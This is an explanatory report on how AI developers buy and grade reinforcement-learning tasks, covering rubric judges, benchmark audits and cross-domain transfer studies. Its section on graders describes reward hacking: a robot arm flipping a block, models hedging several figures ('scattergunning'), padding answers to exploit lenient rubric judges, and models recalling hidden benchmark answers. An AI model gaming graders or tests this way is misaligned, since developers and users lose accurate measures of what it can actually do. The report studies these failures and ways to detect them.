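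Pass rates change as the model improves. One interviewee suggested starting with a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 percent, because some of those at zero become learnable after some training. A developer might drop a task once its pass rate reaches about 70 percent, probably because the model has little left to learn from it and the developer can use the compute on something harder. The size of the training signal alone does not explain that limit, because for a pass rate p it averages 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 at 50 percent and still 0.92 at 70 percent.

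Developers can also find tasks of the right difficulty by selecting them from a large pool. For one stage of Qwen 3's training, Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers. Patel and AJ explain that these had to be new to the model, varied, and as hard as possible while remaining within its abilities. Finding them took a lot of computation, because measuring a question's difficulty requires a model to attempt it repeatedly. This kind of filtering may also affect how well the training transfers to other tasks.

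Rubrics help with long tasks that a model almost never completes. A response that meets 28 of 30 criteria scores higher than one that meets 15, so a set of attempts can provide a training signal even if none of them meets every criterion. On the public test that accompanies Surge's training set, the best model met every criterion in only 40.4 percent of tasks.

However, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. If seven attempts score 0.80 and the eighth scores 0.83, the eighth gets +2.65, the same as if it had been the only success among eight. If the extra 0.03 comes from one criterion that the judge credited by mistake, the model learns from that mistake as strongly as it would from a real success. Small errors by the judge do the most damage when the attempts are otherwise equally good.

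### When the grader rewards the wrong thing

Reward hacking is older than language models. Patel and AJ recall a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. Similarly, if a coding environment includes the project's later history, the model can look up the programmer's actual fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the most important quality of a task is that it resists such tricks, and one founder said achieving this takes "many many iterations".

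In July 2026, Mercor found a subtler case, which Bennett and colleagues call "scattergunning". Many criteria in APEX-Agents checked only that a response included the right figure, so models that gave several figures were more likely to pass, even though a banker would be expected to commit to one valuation. Experts audited the tasks three times to make sure each had a single answer, and Mercor introduced a judge that gives no credit for an item if the response hedges. Some older models lost more than 20 percent under the new grading, even though the instructions warned them not to hedge. The stricter judge also wrongly rejected 8.0 percent of items, up from 5.3 percent.

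APEX-Agents is a test, so this flaw mainly distorted a ranking, but in training it would teach a model to hedge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, another Scale AI study, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a model trains against an unreliable judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. They then used three leading models to check the judge's verdicts.

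With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score rose steeply while the score from the three checkers soon levelled off. Among the criteria that the judge newly credited at each stage, the share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They credited a compound criterion when the response met only part of it, as the lenient judge did in the bicarbonate example, or they credited claims that the response only implied, or they accepted something related to the topic but different from what the criterion required.

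Better judges do not solve the whole problem. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they did not. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

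The rubrics probably explain this. About 90 percent of their weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material, so the easiest way to score well was to write more. Models generated these rubrics, but the balance was only somewhat better in HealthBench, OpenAI's test with criteria written by physicians, where 76 percent of the weight rewarded inclusion.

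The checkers are also models and may favor shorter answers, and each result comes from one training run. Even so, the fall in factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a checker's preference. It also suggests that an expert's time would be most valuable for writing criteria against serious mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues found that the result was 37.2 percent with or without the pitfall criteria in model-written rubrics, and they suspect that models are poor at predicting serious mistakes. An experienced doctor or lawyer can write better criteria because they have seen those mistakes.

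Developers can also watch for reward hacking during training. In a simple method described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from a different model family rescores the model's responses to tasks unlike those in training, once every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores keep rising but the stronger judge's do not, the model is probably learning to get high scores from the training judge without giving better responses.

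### Training and testing again

Before a full run, Mercor trained its smaller model repeatedly on 32 tasks. A model that cannot improve on a few tasks it sees many times will not improve on thousands. Tasks that required editing files were much harder for the model to learn than tasks with a written answer, because the grader extracted the files' contents badly when comparing them before and after each attempt. Once Mercor replaced the comparison tool, the model could learn the file-editing tasks.

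The company then trained an open model with 397 billion parameters on 1,928 tasks from experts in consulting, banking and law. The share of APEX-Agents tasks the model solved on a single try rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent. None of the training tasks used a prompt or a simulated workplace from the test. This is a stricter check than setting aside random tasks, since a model trained in a simulated company may have learned where its files are. But the same vendor designed both sets, so if the model learned any habits the vendor's experts share, they would also help it on the test.

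A bad task may cost far less in compute than Mechanize's estimate of $2,400. Foody told Sequoia Capital that a similar run, which trained a different model on 1,800 tasks, used about $500,000 of compute, or roughly $280 a task. At that price, a task may easily cost more to write than to train on.

Mehta and colleagues tested rubric training on a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on about 900 of Surge's tasks and held back another 100 for testing. The share of criteria the model met on the held-back tasks rose from 57.9 to 73.4 percent, almost matching a model about sixty times its size that had not received this training. Surge sells such tasks, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The result also comes from a single run, but a gain of 15.5 points is probably too large to be mostly chance.

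A model that meets 73 percent of criteria can still leave most tasks unfinished. The median task in this set has 19 criteria. If the model had an independent 73.4 percent chance of meeting each one, it would complete only about three such tasks in a thousand. In practice successes cluster, so the true figure is probably higher. Under the same assumption of independence, a model would have to meet each criterion about 95 percent of the time to complete 40 percent of tasks. For a customer who needs a finished contract, the share of tasks completed is therefore a more useful measure than the share of criteria met.

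The same applies to results from Applied Compute, a company that trains models for business customers. Its legal model raised the share of criteria met on held-back tasks from 85.3 to 91.3 percent. This cut the number of unmet criteria by about 40 percent, but almost one criterion in eleven was still unmet. Multiples can also mislead when the starting score is very low. *BankerToolBench* (2026) reports a thirteenfold improvement after training a small model on 80 banking tasks, but the model's average score started at 0.01.

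Gunjal and colleagues measured how much the rubric itself helps by training models with different methods on 3,500 HealthBench questions and testing them on 1,000 others. A model trained to imitate expert answers scored 20.4 percent. Reinforcement learning with a single overall grade from the judge reached 23.9 percent when the judge had no rubric or reference answer, 31.7 percent when it had a reference answer, and 34.8 percent when it had physicians' rubrics instead. Giving one overall grade based on all the criteria had worked better than adding up the criteria's weights.

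The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues also used for evaluation. Mahmoud and colleagues later found this model very easy to exploit, so some of the gain may be skill at satisfying the judge. The advantage over a reference answer alone is about three points, which is small enough for this to matter.

In that comparison, rubrics written by a model with a reference answer did slightly better than the physicians' rubrics, with a score of 35.9 percent, compared with 32.0 percent when the model had no reference answer. This result seems to contradict Foody, who argues that Anthropic's Claude Fable could not write reliable criteria for its own mistakes and might get half of them wrong. But Gunjal and colleagues were training a small model with rubrics from a much stronger one, and Foody accepts that a weaker model can learn from tasks that a stronger one writes. The developers of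 the strongest models have no better model to write their rubrics, so they have the most reason to pay experts. Other developers may need experts mainly for the reference answers.

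## How do developers decide which abilities to train?

Models fail at far more kinds of work than any developer can afford to write tasks for. Developers don't publish how they choose which kinds to train, so the evidence comes from their purchases, their vendors, and the tests they design. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI labs concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Most of the known purchases fit that description, although developers also care about public rankings, their own research, and what their users complain about.

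### What makes an ability attractive

Software repair is probably the clearest example of an ability that is inexpensive to check. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks whose developers started with about 450,000 pull requests. A model worked out how to install each project, and a program ran the tests before and after the programmer's change. The developers kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change and all the failing tests passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty of the pull requests, but nobody had to write them. Paying experts to write that many would cost over $4 million even at $200 each.

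The material for new tasks can still run short. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring failed start-ups just to turn their private code into tasks.

Office work is harder to check, but employers pay a lot for it. Junior investment bankers often work more than 80 hours a week on live deals and spend much of that time building financial models in Excel. In *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, El Chmouri (2025) reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers writing prompts and building such models for stock market listings, restructurings and other deals. The project, code-named Mercury, paid them $150 an hour.

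Bloomberg saw documents about Mercury, and an unnamed person described the pay and the working methods. OpenAI did not dispute the account. It said outside suppliers recruit, manage and pay the experts who help improve and evaluate its models. So OpenAI commissioned the work but probably did not employ the bankers itself.

The bankers submitted one financial model a week and corrected any problems a reviewer found. They had to follow industry conventions, even for margin sizes and italicized percentages. Such conventions may make it easier to train AI on finance than the field's complexity suggests, because a grader can clearly check whether the work follows them.

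A shortage of experts does not seem to have limited Mercury. Applicants had a 20-minute interview with a chatbot, a test on financial statements and a modelling exercise, and some who were accepted were still MBA students. In a profession this large, supply mainly affects the price. Foody told Sequoia Capital that a ten-hour task at $150 an hour costs $1,500 before Mercor's margin.

Developers also want models that can help build the next model. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028, and Google DeepMind has mostly sought environments for coding and computer use, particularly ones related to machine learning. Prime Intellect, which runs a public exchange for environments, has offered bounties for AI research tasks such as training a small language model as fast as possible. Because developers use this kind of ability themselves, they may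 pay for tasks that few other companies would want. Coding ability is useful for research and can also be sold to customers, which helps explain why coding is still the field in most demand.

Evidence from users mostly affects how a model behaves in conversation. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, summarise what the user wanted, then rate and criticise several possible replies. According to internal documents Cox saw, contractors were training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as a person. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. OpenAI's contractors don't see usernames, and the company filters out personal details first, but it acknowledges that the filter misses some.

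Conversations with chatbots are a good guide to what people already ask for. But someone who has learned that a chatbot cannot do their accounts will probably stop asking, so these conversations over-represent requests for abilities that models already partly have.

### From mathematics to office work

Barber and Denain trace the current wave of training to OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Foody says Mercor's first big project was for deep research, in which a model searches the web and writes a report. Search was the only tool the model needed, so experts could write rubrics without anyone copying an application. In 2025 developers began buying copies of websites and office software on a large scale, because models could not do much useful work without the tools people have on their laptops. Tasks in finance, law and medicine use these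 copies heavily.

Developers don't follow this order strictly. Mercury's bankers were already at work in October 2025, and OpenAI's physicians had written their medical rubrics by mid-2025. Computer use and office work also overlap, since filing an expense report requires a model to use the software and follow the company's rules.

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought "math might be shrinking", and a founder expected office workflows to "explode" in 2026. Neither gave figures, and the founder sells environments. Still, Foody's account of his sales suggests the same shift, and the weaker transfer from mathematics tasks gives developers another reason to buy fewer of them.

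Demand for mathematics tasks could fall even if developers were still interested in mathematics. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, OpenAI advertises a score of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult problems, and claims to lead in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. A score of 98 percent leaves almost nothing to gain on that test, which could by itself make similar tasks less attractive to buy.

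### Benchmarks as purchasing targets

When asked at Sequoia Capital how he prices data, Foody said that customers want to be "at the frontier on a given leaderboard". Mercor works backwards from what that position is worth to the customer to estimate how many tasks it would take and what to charge for each. In such a sale, whoever designed the benchmark has in effect decided much of what data the customer buys.

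Benchmarks have also influenced the form of training tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments used to resemble the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and that newer ones add the project trackers and code editors that programmers use at work.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of issues that programmers had already resolved in 12 public Python projects. A model receives the issue and the old code, and hidden tests check its fix. Some of the tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems and in 2024 published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported scores on it whenever they released a model.

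Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4 percent of them had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the issue, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.

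That percentage amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If a model could pass these only by luck or memory, skill alone would get it to about 84 percent, not far above the best score at the time. A much higher score would then be suspicious.

OpenAI also found evidence that models had memorized some tasks. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some of them. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the issue didn't mention. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to stop too. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, its page that tracks results. The projects are public, so the models probably saw the repairs in bulk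 training text, and the audit does not show that anyone bought tasks to raise a score.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. After another audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of these tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

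The audit figures help show how much of that rise was real. Engineers marked 34.1 percent of the tasks as broken. In 9.4 percent of the benchmark, the main fault was that the tests were too lenient. The other 24.7 percent were mostly unfair to correct solutions, so a model that failed all of them could score no more than 75.3 percent. If the engineers were right, the best model must have passed some of these tasks by guessing what the tests required or by remembering the answer. But even if the model had gone from failing every broken task to passing them all, that would explain only 34 of the 57 points gained. The other 23 would still have come from sound tasks, although practice on similar problems could account for some of them.

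### GDPval and APEX

OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, and gives its own GDPval as an example. To choose the occupations for *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product, and looked in each for the five occupations with the highest total pay. They excluded any occupation in which less than 60 percent of the work was digital, after weighting each task by its relevance, importance and frequency. The 44 occupations they chose earn a combined $3 trillion a year.

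OpenAI selects occupations for testing if their workers collectively earn a lot and do most of their work on a computer. Although this rule is for choosing what to test, it is also the most explicit statement of priorities that OpenAI has published.

APEX-Agents, the Mercor benchmark described earlier, covers fewer fields in more detail. In the table, the figure for GPT-5.2 comes from Kourabi and Patel, and the figures for GLM 4.7, an open model from Z.ai, come from Foody's talk.

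| | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | 44 occupations, from law and finance to nursing-sector and media work | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law |
| Tasks | 1,320, with 220 public | 480 in 33 simulated workplaces |
| Task writers | Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience | Banking analysts, consultants, lawyers |
| Grading | Experts compare the model's work with a professional's, unlabelled | A model applies experts' criteria |
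| Scores | As good as the professional's work or better: Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6% (2025); GPT-5.2, about 71% (January 2026) | Corporate law tasks: GLM 4.7, 4.7% before training and 26.6% after |

The two sets of scores measure different things, so they should not be compared. A GDPval score of 71 percent doesn't mean a model can do 71 percent of someone's job. The tasks come with all the necessary context, and performance fell when Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less of it. Tasks in the full set take an expert seven hours on average, but *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours for the public ones.

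This kind of grading is too expensive to repeat often. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for each model, and each comparison took an expert more than an hour. For 220 tasks, that is about 2,000 hours per model, or almost $180,000 at Mercor's average rate of $90 an hour. They also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time.

Developers can use a benchmark like this to decide what to train next. GPT-5 lost to the professionals mainly because of bad formatting. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to inspect its pages as images before finishing, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 percent, and the model's win rate rose by five points. They suggest that developers could train models to be this thorough without a reminder.

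Mercor has a further interest in its benchmark because it sells training tasks that raise models' scores on the ranking it publishes. The gains may still be real, but Mercor has good reason to build rankings for fields where it can supply the experts.

OpenAI has also looked for real work outside GDPval. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which relays a Wired report, OpenAI and Handshake asked contractors to upload files from past or current jobs, such as code or presentations, together with the original request for the work. OpenAI gave the contractors a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" for removing confidential information.

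The headline mentions only training, but the article says the files would help both train and evaluate models. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that customers ask for training environments perhaps 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks. But the tasks in the GDPval benchmark also come from professionals' actual work, so files like these could well be for testing.

### Work that gets left out

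Slow feedback makes some abilities very expensive to train. A single biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours or days, according to Kourabi and Patel, while a model can attempt a coding task 64 times at trivial cost. Vendors such as Mercor have no laboratories, but start-ups such as Periodic Labs and Medra are building automated ones. Developers may eventually buy experimental data this way, though each dollar will still buy much less data than it does in software.

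Some work lacks an agreed standard. Two experts from the same occupation grading the same GDPval work agreed only 71 percent of the time. A developer that trains on one expert's verdicts may therefore teach the model that person's taste. Kourabi and Patel still report growing spending on photography, music and design, so the lack of a standard does not rule a field out.

GDPval also omits tasks that involve personal data, proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication between people. Secrecy is a further obstacle for military work. Communication may be the largest gap. When Foody asks people how much of their job involves others, most say 60 or 70 percent, but he thinks only about 1 percent of tests measure it. These are rough guesses from someone who expects to sell simulated coworkers, but GDPval's exclusions support his general point that tests neglect this part of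 work. He also says developers mostly don't yet train agents on tasks that take longer than ten hours.

Small occupations have a simpler disadvantage, which is that training data costs more per worker. Suppose a developer needs 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each to train a model for a profession. That $1 million is $1 per worker in a profession of a million people, but $200 per worker in one of 5,000. GDPval's focus on total pay also favors large occupations. *Joules-to-GDP* introduces 83 tasks from the company Snorkel AI that cover 36 occupations missing from GDPval, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. These tasks can reveal some of a model's weaknesses, but there are far too few of them to train a model for all these jobs.

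### Breadth as the goal

Some evidence suggests that developers care less about individual fields than this account implies. Kourabi and Patel write that developers want more variety as well as more tasks in each field. OpenAI feeds data from its separate programmes back into midtraining, which Kourabi and Patel say improves performance in all areas. A researcher at a younger AI company told Barber and Denain that tasks should draw on common skills. On this view, a banking task is worth buying partly because the model practises finding facts in a large set of files and checking its arithmetic, even if no bank becomes a customer.

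Commercial value probably decides which fields come first, and the desire for variety keeps developers adding more. That desire explains the spending on photography and music better than a search for the most valuable office work does. But a developer that wanted only variety could get it more cheaply than by paying bankers $150 an hour.

Kourabi and Patel expect the choice of scientific field to matter a great deal. They predict that if OpenAI and Google DeepMind train on different experiments, the resulting models will have different specialities. How much broad training can make up for these choices depends on how much a model trained in one field improves in others.

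## Does training on one kind of task improve performance on others?

The most direct way to measure transfer is to train copies of one model on different fields, keep everything else the same, and give all the copies the same tests. The published experiments of this kind use small open models, and they found that a model sometimes improves and sometimes gets worse in fields it wasn't trained on.

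### Six fields compared

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces GURU, a collection of 92,000 tasks with checkable answers, and uses it to compare six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. The logic tasks include zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house and who owns the zebra. In a simulation task, the model predicts the output of a short program without running it. In the table tasks, the model answers questions about tables with several levels of headings.

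The researchers started with two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which had 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and had only been pretrained. They used reinforcement learning to train six copies of each model, each on 3,000 examples from a different field, and a seventh copy on all 18,000 examples.

The table shows the rise in test scores in each field, in percentage points. "Other fields" is the average gain of the five copies that practised a different field. The averages for other fields and all the figures for the larger model are calculated from the scores Cheng and colleagues published for each test.

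| Field tested | 7B: own field | 7B: other fields | 7B: mixed | 32B: own field | 32B: other fields | 32B: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.0 | 10.6 | 19.5 | 27.9 | 24.4 | 34.4 |
| Code | 9.3 | 4.2 | 9.7 | 15.5 | 12.2 | 15.7 |
| Science | 3.7 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 11.9 |
| Logic | 25.4 | 2.5 | 23.7 | 27.4 | 5.1 | 32.5 |
| Simulation | 8.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 11.6 | 3.1 | 14.6 |
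| Tables | 23.2 | 4.3 | 21.7 | 22.3 | 9.4 | 21.8 |

In the smaller model, training on other fields produced more than 60 percent of the gain in mathematics that training on mathematics did. Training on science raised the mathematics score by 16.5 points, compared with 17.0 for training on mathematics. In logic, training on other fields produced only a tenth of the gain that training on logic did. The smaller model scored 4.1 percent on zebra puzzles both before training and after training on mathematics, code, science or tables, but 42.2 percent after training on logic.

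Cheng and colleagues think the difference comes from pretraining. Pretraining data contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so training in almost any field helps a model use what it already learned about these subjects. The data contains far fewer logic puzzles and program simulations, so the model has to learn these from examples of the same kind. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how much of each field was in Qwen2.5's pretraining data.

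The fields also divide less neatly than this explanation implies. Training on other fields helped the smaller model about as much with tables (4.3 points) as with code (4.2 points). Code looks like a field that benefits from transfer mainly because training on code examples raised its score by only 9.3 points, while training on table examples raised the table score by 23.2. The science row is weak evidence because it comes from one test of 200 questions, where a score near 30 percent has a standard error of about three points.

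Transfer was stronger in the larger model. Training on other fields produced 42 percent of the gain on table tasks that training on tables did, compared with 18 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model. Mathematics training also raised the larger model's score on puzzles about ordering objects from 39.2 to 54.0 percent. *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025), an account from MBZUAI, the university where several of the researchers work, describes reasoning as a collection of separate skills and quotes Cheng as saying that mathematics training does not improve logic. That claim roughly fits the smaller model but is too strong for the larger one.

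### How much of the gain is real transfer?

The large gains in mathematics are somewhat suspect. Before training, the larger model scored 46.9 percent on MATH500, a standard set of problems, while the smaller one scored 57.0 percent. The larger model is unlikely to have known less mathematics. It probably scored lower because it often failed to finish its answers or put them in the form the grader required. Practice in any field could correct these failures.

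Cheng and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving every copy the same instructions and training until scores stopped rising. But if a model learns to format its answers in the first few steps, its total gain still includes that improvement. They also cite experiments in which random or even incorrect rewards raised the mathematics scores of Qwen models, though the effect was much weaker in other model families. If random rewards can raise scores, a higher mathematics score after practice with tables is weak evidence that the model learned anything about mathematics from the tables.

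Harder tests are probably a better guide because a model can't pass them through correct formatting alone. On HumanEval, which asks for short programming functions, logic training raised the smaller model's score from 72.6 to 82.9 percent, close to the 84.1 percent that code training achieved. On the harder contest problems of LiveCodeBench, logic training raised it only from 10.8 to 12.2 percent, while code training raised it to 18.6. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, code and logic training also helped much less than training on the subject itself, adding 4.2 and 2.9 points compared with 11.7 for mathematics training. Science training was an exception, adding 12.1 points, possibly because many science questions require calculation. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth over three points.

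Longer reasoning does not seem to explain the transfer either. During training, answers to mathematics and science questions grew longer, but answers to code, logic and table questions grew shorter. Training on table questions still raised the smaller model's mathematics score by 11.5 points.

### Mixing fields and filtering for difficulty

The mixed copy of the smaller model did better than the single-field copies in mathematics, code and science, and was at most 1.7 points behind in the other fields. The mixed copy of the larger model did better in every field except tables, where it was half a point behind.

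The comparison is not quite fair, since the mixed copies trained on six times as much data. Each had the same 3,000 examples from the field being tested, plus 15,000 from other fields. The result therefore shows that adding data from other fields does little harm and often helps. A developer who can afford only 3,000 tasks needs a different experiment, one that compares training on 3,000 tasks from one field with training on 500 from each of six.

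Cheng and colleagues then trained both models on the full dataset and compared them with open models that others had trained mostly on mathematics or science. Across 17 tests, the smaller GURU model averaged 43.3 percent, while its best competitor averaged 35.4 percent. More than a quarter of that lead came from zebra puzzles, where the GURU model scored 39.4 percent and no competitor scored above 1 percent.

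Two of the 17 tests came from outside all six fields. On these, the smaller GURU model scored 35.8 and 18.6 percent, slightly below the 39.6 and 19.8 percent of a competitor with narrower training. The larger GURU model led on both, but by only 0.2 points on one. So broad training helped mainly because it included the fields being tested, and the evidence that it helps with tasks outside those fields is mixed. These comparisons are also less controlled, because the competing models differ in more than the fields they were trained on.

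The difficulty of the training questions matters too. The GURU team removed questions that a weak model almost always solved and questions that a strong model never solved. They trained the smaller model for 200 steps on either filtered or unfiltered math questions to test how the filtering affected transfer.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.8 | 78.6 | +2.8 |
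| AMC (mathematics) | 52.1 | 58.4 | +6.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.8 | 21.7 | +5.9 |
| HumanEval (code) | 82.3 | 73.1 | −9.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 11.1 | 10.7 | −0.4 |
| HiTab (tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt (tables) | 32.0 | 35.5 | +3.5 |

The model scored 72.6 on HumanEval before training, so unfiltered mathematics added almost ten points and filtered mathematics added almost nothing. The mathematics examples in the main experiment also came from the filtered set, which may be why they helped so little with code. If this result holds for other models, a developer that buys only tasks near the limit of a model's ability will make faster progress in the chosen field but smaller gains in others. Buying a few easier tasks as well might preserve those gains at little cost, but the evidence is one pair of runs.

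GURU's results probably also look better than what a developer would see in practice, because the researchers tested each copy every ten steps and reported the version with the best average across all the tests. This method would mostly hide any loss of ability in other fields late in training, such as the drop on HumanEval after about 100 steps of training on filtered mathematics.

### When agents lose ability elsewhere

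In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), working mainly at Meta, found such losses in agents. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in one of four environments at a time and tested it in the other three. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the model issues commands such as "open fridge". SciWorld requires similar handling of objects in a laboratory. In WebShop, the model searches an online shop for a product that fits a request, and in Sokoban, it pushes a box across a grid without trapping it against a wall.

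The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld. The researchers first trained it briefly with reinforcement learning on shopping, then fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and its own sessions from ALFWorld and WebShop. They started the main runs from this version, repeated each three times, and averaged results from the later part of training.

The table shows changes in success rate, in percentage points. The third column averages the changes in the three environments where that copy did not train.

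| Trained in | Change there | Average change elsewhere | Characters per observation | Average steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |

Scores fell in all 12 combinations of training and test environment. Liu and colleagues write that Sokoban "generalizes" better than ALFWorld, by which they mean that training on Sokoban lowered scores less. The drop from training on ALFWorld may be even larger than the table shows, because the paper reports two different shopping scores after that training and the table uses the higher one.

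Training on one environment could hurt performance on another even when the two were similar. SciWorld resembles ALFWorld much more than it resembles Sokoban, but training on ALFWorld's household tasks cut the SciWorld success rate from 18.0 to 10.0 percent, while training on Sokoban cut it only to 13.0 percent. Perhaps a model trained on household tasks issues household commands in a laboratory, where they are slightly wrong.

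The Sokoban copy still kept more of its other abilities than the ALFWorld copy after Liu and colleagues trained it for twice as long, by which point its success rate in Sokoban had risen by 68.4 points. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the ALFWorld copy drifted further from its starting point because it learned more in its own environment.

They attribute the difference to two properties of the environments. One is how much the model has to read at each step, which they measure in characters. The other is how much planning a task requires, which they estimate from the average number of steps, counting each failed attempt as 50 steps, the maximum. Sokoban and SciWorld rank fairly high on both. ALFWorld's observations are short, and WebShop needs little planning.

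With only four environments, many explanations would fit, and the researchers call this evidence indicative. The planning measure is especially doubtful because it counts failures as 50 steps, so an environment where the model usually fails will appear to need more planning even if it doesn't. Ranking the four environments by steps gives the same order as ranking them by the starting model's failure rate. Difficulty could therefore be what matters, though that would be hard to reconcile with GURU's finding that harder mathematics transferred less well to easy code.

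The evidence about information is better because Liu and colleagues changed the information directly. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details to what the model read, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor displaying a shopping page, without changing the tasks. The copy trained in WebShop succeeded at 25.8 percent of ALFWorld tasks with the added details and 17.0 percent without them, compared with 21.9 percent before any of this training. The copies trained in Sokoban and ALFWorld gained much less, an average of 6 or 7 percent of their scores in other environments. Irrelevant text costs almost nothing to add, so a developer could try it in any environment it has already bought.

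### What earlier training protects

The fine-tuning before reinforcement learning also affected how well the model retained other abilities. Sokoban training reduced its success rate in WebShop by 56 percent without the fine-tuning, but by only 11 percent with it, even though the WebShop sessions in the fine-tuning data were the model's own attempts and included failures. A model seems able to retain an ability fairly well if it has recently seen the environment, even without good examples to imitate.

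Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on Sokoban, which was not in the fine-tuning data. WebShop training barely changed the Sokoban success rate of the version without fine-tuning but cut that of the fine-tuned version by 36 percent. Fine-tuning protected performance in the fields it covered but made performance in the missing one more vulnerable to later training. Developers often use midtraining in a similar way, so performance in a field they leave out may decline twice, first during midtraining and again when they train heavily on something else.

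Liu and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning during training helped preserve abilities outside the training environment, even when it did not improve the score within it.

These losses do not necessarily contradict GURU's gains. The GURU models came straight from pretraining and had a lot to gain from any practice at answering questions, while the Llama model had already learned to follow instructions and had some practice in every environment except Sokoban. GURU tasks also share a simple form, a question followed by one answer. Each agent environment has its own commands and way of describing what happened, so a habit that works in one can cause errors in another. The choice of model family and of which results to report may also account for some of the difference.

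### Imitation, reinforcement and tools

Many developers hoped that training on mathematics would improve reasoning generally. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that did well on mathematics. They compared the models' improvement at mathematics with their improvement at other reasoning tasks, such as science questions and planning, and at tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation. Some models had improved at all three kinds of task, while others had improved only at mathematics.

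The training method appears to explain part of this. According to Liu and colleagues, Huan's group found that reinforcement learning preserves more ability in other fields than supervised fine-tuning does. One likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce someone else's wording, even in parts of an answer that don't affect whether it is correct. Reinforcement learning selects among answers the model already produces, so it can improve results with less change to the model's other behavior. But released models also differ in their starting points and data, so a survey of them cannot isolate the cause as well as GURU can.

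Skill with a tool may transfer better than knowledge of a subject. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, which lets a model write a short program and read the result. They then tested the models on graduate-level science questions, problems that require a theorem, and questions on subjects including physics, business and philosophy.

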